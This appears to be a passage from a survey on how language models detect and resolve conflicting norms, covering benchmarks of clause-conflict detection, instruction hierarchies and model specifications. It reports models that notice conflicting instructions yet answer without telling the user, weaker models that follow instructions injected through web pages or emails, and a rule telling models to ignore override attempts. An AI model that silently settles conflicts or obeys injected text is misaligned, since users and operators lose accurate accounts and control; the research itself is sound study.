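1. A model adds a sentence to each clause that explains what it does and to whom it applies. "The supervisor shall approve all requests" means little until we know that the requests are for vacation leave.
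2. The program retrieves the clauses closest in meaning to each clause. A contradictory clause may not be among the very closest, so a model also writes an imaginary clause that would contradict the original, and the program favours real clauses that resemble it.
3. A small, cheap model screens these pairs and keeps any that might conflict.
4. A model reads each remaining pair again, along with the five clauses on either side, which may contain an exception.

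One collection of local-government policies has 1,755 clauses, which form about 1.54 million pairs, and the second step keeps about 31,000 of them. On three collections, the program's F1 score, which combines the share of conflicts it finds with the share of its reports that are correct, was between 0.840 and 0.921. Giving a model all the documents at once, or using a standard classifier for contradictory sentences, produced scores of at most 0.340. Much of the improvement came from context, as the added sentences raised the share of conflicts retrieved from 74% to 98% and the neighbouring clauses cut false alarms from 29 to 5.

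These scores probably overstate the program's performance, because Sami and colleagues wrote the conflicting clauses for two of the three collections themselves. They used methods such as inverting an obligation, which the second step also prompts a model to imagine. The five contradictions that the program found in unaltered documents and that people then confirmed are more convincing. Three were in a university's regulations and two in a US federal personnel manual. Nobody knows how many others the program missed. It also compares only two clauses at a time, so it would miss the conflict over the two archives.

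Older tools do worse than language models on real text. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), a tool called PolicyLint reported five contradictions across ten privacy policies. All five were in the retailer Shein's policy, and none was genuine. Every language model tested did better, but there was no answer key to measure how many contradictions they missed. *Policy Central* (2026), a paper on police policy, also cites evidence that current models fail to detect conflicts across clinical guidelines.

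### Mistaking words for norms

A model has to recognise a norm before it can notice a conflict, and it may rely too much on words such as "must". Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked people and models how strongly various sentences express an obligation, with and without such words. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (a clear one), the average scores were:

| Sentences | People | GPT-4o |
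|---|---|---|
| Everyday situations, without "must" or similar | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Everyday situations, with it | 3.33 | 4.90 |
| Duties, without it | 3.11 | 0.30 |
| Duties, with it | 4.17 | 4.95 |

The word also affects people's judgements, but GPT-4o's judgements depend almost entirely on it. In a larger test with yes-or-no answers, models answered that there was an obligation in 86% of the everyday situations on average with "must", and in 64% with "have to".

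The wording of the question may explain some of this. Park and colleagues mostly asked whether a sentence was "deontic", and a sentence with "must" arguably is, even if it is only advice to take an umbrella. But the pattern persisted when they asked whether the sentence requires compliance in all cases.

The two halves of this bias lead to opposite errors in an agent that reads contracts. It might treat "you must try our free service" as an obligation and report a conflict that does not exist. It might also read "project data are confidential" as a plain description and miss the ban on publishing. Park and colleagues found that combining worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduces the bias.

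Many norms are not stated in the text. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tests models on short descriptions of scenes in which someone makes an ambiguous request. If a cook asks for "the mug" when one mug is clean and two are dirty, the norm of cooking with clean tools implies that the cook means the clean one. A program generated the test's 9,000 scenes from 51 that people had checked. GPT-4.1 chose the right object in 57% of them. Its score rose to 60% when it was also given a formal description of the scene, and to 99.6% when it was given a list of the norms as well, so nearly all of the improvement came from the list.

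Two of the nine categories in this test involve conflicts, such as whether to deal with a hazard or a dirty item first. GPT-4.1's near-perfect score does not show that it can resolve these conflicts, because the list gives the priority of each norm. People were also least sure about these scenes, and picked only the expected object in just 37% and 31% of their answers for the two categories.

Models explain a norm more easily when a story revolves around it. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested five models on 30 short stories about norms such as knocking before entering a room, and on comic strips of the same stories. The models answered 95% of the questions correctly from text and 84% from images. They had the most trouble with stories in which someone punishes a bystander for failing to punish an offender. Each story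 concerns one norm, so the test does not cover conflicts.

### Noticing a conflict and staying silent

Tests show that language models can detect far more conflicts between instructions than they mention. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 100 writing tasks with several requirements each and added requirements that contradict the existing ones. One email, for example, has to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. When the researchers asked models whether an instruction contained a conflict, DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 score of 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3%.

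The same models behaved differently when they only had to do the task. With one or two conflicts in the instruction, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but alerted the user in only 45% of cases, usually by asking for clarification.

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) found the same gap with conflicting roles. They told five small and mid-sized models to be two opposite characters at once, such as a risk-seeker and a risk-averse person, and gave neither character priority. When asked whether the two were compatible, the models raised a conflict in 96% of replies. In ordinary tasks, such as advising someone whether to bet a day's income on the horses, half the replies mentioned no tension.

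The 96% may be too high, because every pair in the test was opposed and the question itself suggests a problem. He and colleagues avoided this by including instructions without conflicts. The models followed one character and dropped the other in 45% of replies, and offered a compromise in 30%. About a third of the compromises favoured one character. For instance, when a model had to be both a buyer and a seller, most of its compromises favoured the buyer.

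The outcome also depended on how the prompt combined the two characters. Naming them separately led to more replies that answered for each in turn, while merging their traits into one description led to more one-sided replies. These changes shifted the mix of strategies almost nine times as much as ordinary rewording did. So someone writing a prompt can unintentionally change how a model settles a conflict without changing what either norm requires.

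An agent's failure to mention a conflict matters little in a five-sentence email, since the user can count the sentences. It matters far more if the research agent publishes the data and delivers a good report, because its owner may first hear of the conflict from the funder. One remedy is to tell the model to look for conflicts and ask about them. When He and colleagues tried this, GPT-4o asked for clarification in 96% of cases with a conflict, but also in 40% of cases without one. At those rates, if one instruction in 20 contained a conflict, nearly nine in ten of the model's questions would be unnecessary, and users would soon stop reading them.

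A model that breaks a norm may have missed the conflict or noticed it and gone ahead. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes a way to tell which happened. In the test, a user asks for a reply in French when a higher-priority instruction requires English. The researchers check which language the model uses, and separately ask it whether the request conflicts with a higher instruction and whether its own reply broke one. A model that replies in French but answers both questions correctly needs a different remedy from one that also gets both questions wrong.

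### Ranking instructions by where they come from

Developers mainly handle such conflicts with the instruction hierarchy, which Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024. The system prompt, written by the service's operator, outranks the user's messages, which outrank text returned by tools such as web searches. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on a hierarchy that adds a developer level between system and user. The instruction hierarchy is a form of lex superior, except that a norm's rank depends directly on the channel through which it arrives and only indirectly on who issued it.

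Suppose the research agent's owner puts the funder's contract in the system prompt, and the agent finds the non-profit's terms on a web page. Under the hierarchy, the web page has no authority to give instructions, so the agent withholds the data. Ignoring the page's instructions would be right if the page were trying to hijack the agent, but the terms bind the owner as soon as the agent uses the service. To avoid a breach, the agent has to treat the page as evidence of an obligation, not as a command. If the agent instead reads both contracts as attachments, they have the same rank, and the hierarchy can't be used to resolve the conflict.

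How reliably models follow the ranking varies enormously. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 configurations of models on 2,323 conflicts. These are some of the scores, as the percentage of cases in which the model kept to the higher-ranking instruction:

| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
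| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

The test dates from July 2026, before the current flagship models, which may well do better. The best models tested followed the hierarchy almost all of the time, while the weaker ones often followed whatever instructions appeared in a web page or an email.

Compliance also depended on the content of the norm. Models obeyed a system prompt's ban on one particular tool in 89.5% of cases, but a ban on all tools in only 53.2%. Adding a clause that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance on direct requests from 78.3% to 93.2%.

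Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, point out that a system prompt differs from a user's message in three ways at once. It comes first, it has its own channel, and it reads like a policy. They varied these separately in 14 open-weight models, using instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as different ways of capitalising the same name. Across nearly 1.9 million replies, they found that:

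- When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the first one won in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either, depending on the model.
- When the lines were in separate messages, the first one won in only 23% to 63%.
- In tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, a policy at the start of the system prompt won less often than the same policy in a labelled user message. This held for every model, so the official channel made the policy weaker.
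- At most 2.9% of replies in two-way conflicts flagged the conflict or hedged. (A keyword search produced this figure, so it may have missed some.)

When messages conflicted, Qwen 3 models mostly followed the latest one, in effect applying lex posterior (the later norm prevails) without being told to. When the conflict was within a single message, they mostly followed the earlier instruction. He et al., by contrast, found that models tend to follow the later of two conflicting requirements in the same instruction. The two tests used different models, and He et al. used much longer instructions, so neither result reliably predicts what another model will do.

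Stating the ranks explicitly does not fix this. Laddha and colleagues also labelled each instruction with a priority and told the models that a lower number meant higher priority. Reasoning before answering helped the Qwen models, but no model in the study could follow even two levels of priority 95% of the time. An older kind of ranking program would apply the same labels without error.

When instructions conflict, part of the difficulty for a language model is acting on an instruction after working out that it takes priority. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that some of the eight models it tested favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for the rest the source of the instruction made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user. Yet its internal activity showed which side would win, and altering that activity raised its compliance with the system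 prompt from 13% to 53%. This intervention covered only four conflicts, all about matters such as format and style.

Training may also teach a model to rank instructions wrongly. Developers often use one model to judge another's answers, and *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that judge models tend to prefer answers that obey the user and violate the system prompt. Most judges did significantly worse than random guessing on items from an earlier test full of such conflicts. Training a model on these judges' verdicts would reward it for obeying the user over the system prompt when the two conflict.

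### Contradictions inside model specifications

Developers also publish specifications for how their models should behave, and these can contain conflicts. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) searches for such conflicts using over 300,000 generated scenarios that force a choice between two values. The researchers collected answers from twelve leading models and looked for scenarios where the answers diverged. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios with high disagreement. The researchers found principles that contradict each other, principles open to several readings, and cases where the specification was not detailed enough to determine which of two answers was better.

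*Mind the Gap* (2026), summarising this work, notes that even models trained on the same specification diverged. When a specification does not settle a conflict, the people and programs that rank answers during training have to settle it, and they may do so differently from case to case.

Using disagreement between models to flag possible conflicts is clever because nobody has to translate the specification into logic or know which two principles to compare. But it can only identify passages worth reading. Models can disagree about a clear rule because one of them was badly trained, and a contradiction can stay hidden if they all favour the same side of it. The buyer and seller prompts show that models do share such leanings.

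### Translating the text into logic

A system could combine language models with formal methods by having a model translate norms into a formal language and a solver check the formulas for conflicts. The solver would return the same result for the same formulas, but that result could be wrong if the model mistranslated a norm.

*PolicyKG* (2026) describes a system that turns an institution's policies into machine-readable rules. Its language model was good at telling rules from other sentences, and it correctly labelled 86.9% of rules as obligations, permissions or prohibitions. Its worst mistake was labelling 22 of 75 permissions as obligations, because "may" is ambiguous.

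This error is serious for conflict detection. If the funder's permission to claim for travel is mislabelled as a duty, the solver reports an unavoidable conflict with the ban on expense claims, when the conflict in the contract is avoidable. Errors also accumulate when a program compares norms. If each label is right 86.9% of the time and the errors are independent, both labels are right in about 76% of pairs. This figure excludes mistakes about the parties, the action and the dates.

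Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, tested how much the choice of logic matters. Their 103 problems each have premises, a conclusion and an explanation that is meant to connect them. In one, a patient who is confused by a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. Respect for autonomy is a reason not to treat, and the patient's wellbeing is a reason to treat. The explanation resolves the conflict by arguing that a confused refusal is not an autonomous decision. The system handles a problem as follows:

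1. A language model translates the premises, explanation and conclusion into the chosen logic.
2. The system checks that the formulas are well formed and that the premises do not contradict each other.
3. A theorem prover, Isabelle, tries to derive the conclusion.
4. If the proof fails, the model sees which step failed, revises the explanation and tries again, up to three times.

The best combination, GPT-4o with a logic called KD, succeeded on 80 of the 103 problems. Ordinary first-order logic, which has no built-in notion of obligation, led to fewer syntax errors but also fewer valid explanations. Two richer deontic logics, designed for duties that arise after a breach, led to more syntax errors.

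KD is standard deontic logic, including the axiom that rules out conflicting obligations. If the research agent's owner gave this system both contracts, the second step would reject them as contradictory. That rejection could alert the owner to a conflict, but a mistranslated clause would trigger it too, so somebody would have to check. The medical example avoids this problem because the explanation has already removed the conflict in plain language. The prover checks that the conclusion follows, but not whether the patient's fever undercuts the refusal. And since the model may rewrite the explanation after each failure, a successful proof shows that some argument for the conclusion is valid, though it may not be the original argument.

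Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, complain that very little research on normative systems has carried over to AI alignment. They outline a design that combines norms and values, in which norms determine the acceptable actions in each state and the agent picks the most valuable of these. An unresolved conflict is a state with no acceptable action. This definition is attractive because it covers conflicts among any number of norms, including the conflict about the two archives.

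Sileno and Zurek give two example definitions of "acceptable", but taken literally, both miss the research agent's conflict. Under the first, everything that is not forbidden is acceptable, so the agent may withhold the data even though it has a duty to publish. Under the second, only permitted and obligatory actions are acceptable, so the agent may publish despite the ban. The first definition detects the conflict if the designer adds that a duty to take one action forbids all the others, as Neufeld's supervisor for Pac-Man does.

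### Conventions that spread by imitation

Language-model agents can also acquire norms from one another, without any document. Chowdhury and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in which large groups of agents spontaneously developed collective biases and shared names for things, and a minority could change the prevailing convention. Chowdhury and colleagues also mention an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents that talked to each other developed rules about punishing those who fail to punish.

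A toy model shows how copying alone can replace one norm with another. Suppose all the agents in a large population pass each other on the left, except for a few who always pass on the right. In each round, every ordinary agent meets three others at random and adopts whatever most of them do. If x is the share of agents who pass on the right and c is the share who never change, the share in the next round is

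c + (1 − c)(3x² − 2x³)

The expression 3x² − 2x³ is the probability that at least two of the three agents pass on the right. The tipping point for c is one agent in nine, or about 11%. With c at 10%, the new convention stops spreading at about 17% of the population. With c at 20%, the share of agents passing on the right rises from 20% to 28%, 36%, 43% and then 52% in four rounds, and eventually reaches 100%.

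The conflict between the two conventions disappears in this model without any agent comparing or ranking them, narrowing one to make room for the other, or negotiating. This works well for passing in an aisle, where either side will do as long as everyone chooses the same one, and the robots from the two merged warehouses could have used something similar.

But the formula doesn't account for whether the new convention is good. If a fifth of the agents in a laboratory always skipped the check for confidential data, and the others copied what they saw, that habit would take over just as quickly. Real models are less mechanical than this, though Wynn and colleagues found that they copy a community's habits whether or not anyone enforces them. The funder's contract would still ban publishing, but a program that compared it with the laboratory's other rules would find no conflict, because the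 norm that had displaced the ban would exist only in the agents' behavior.
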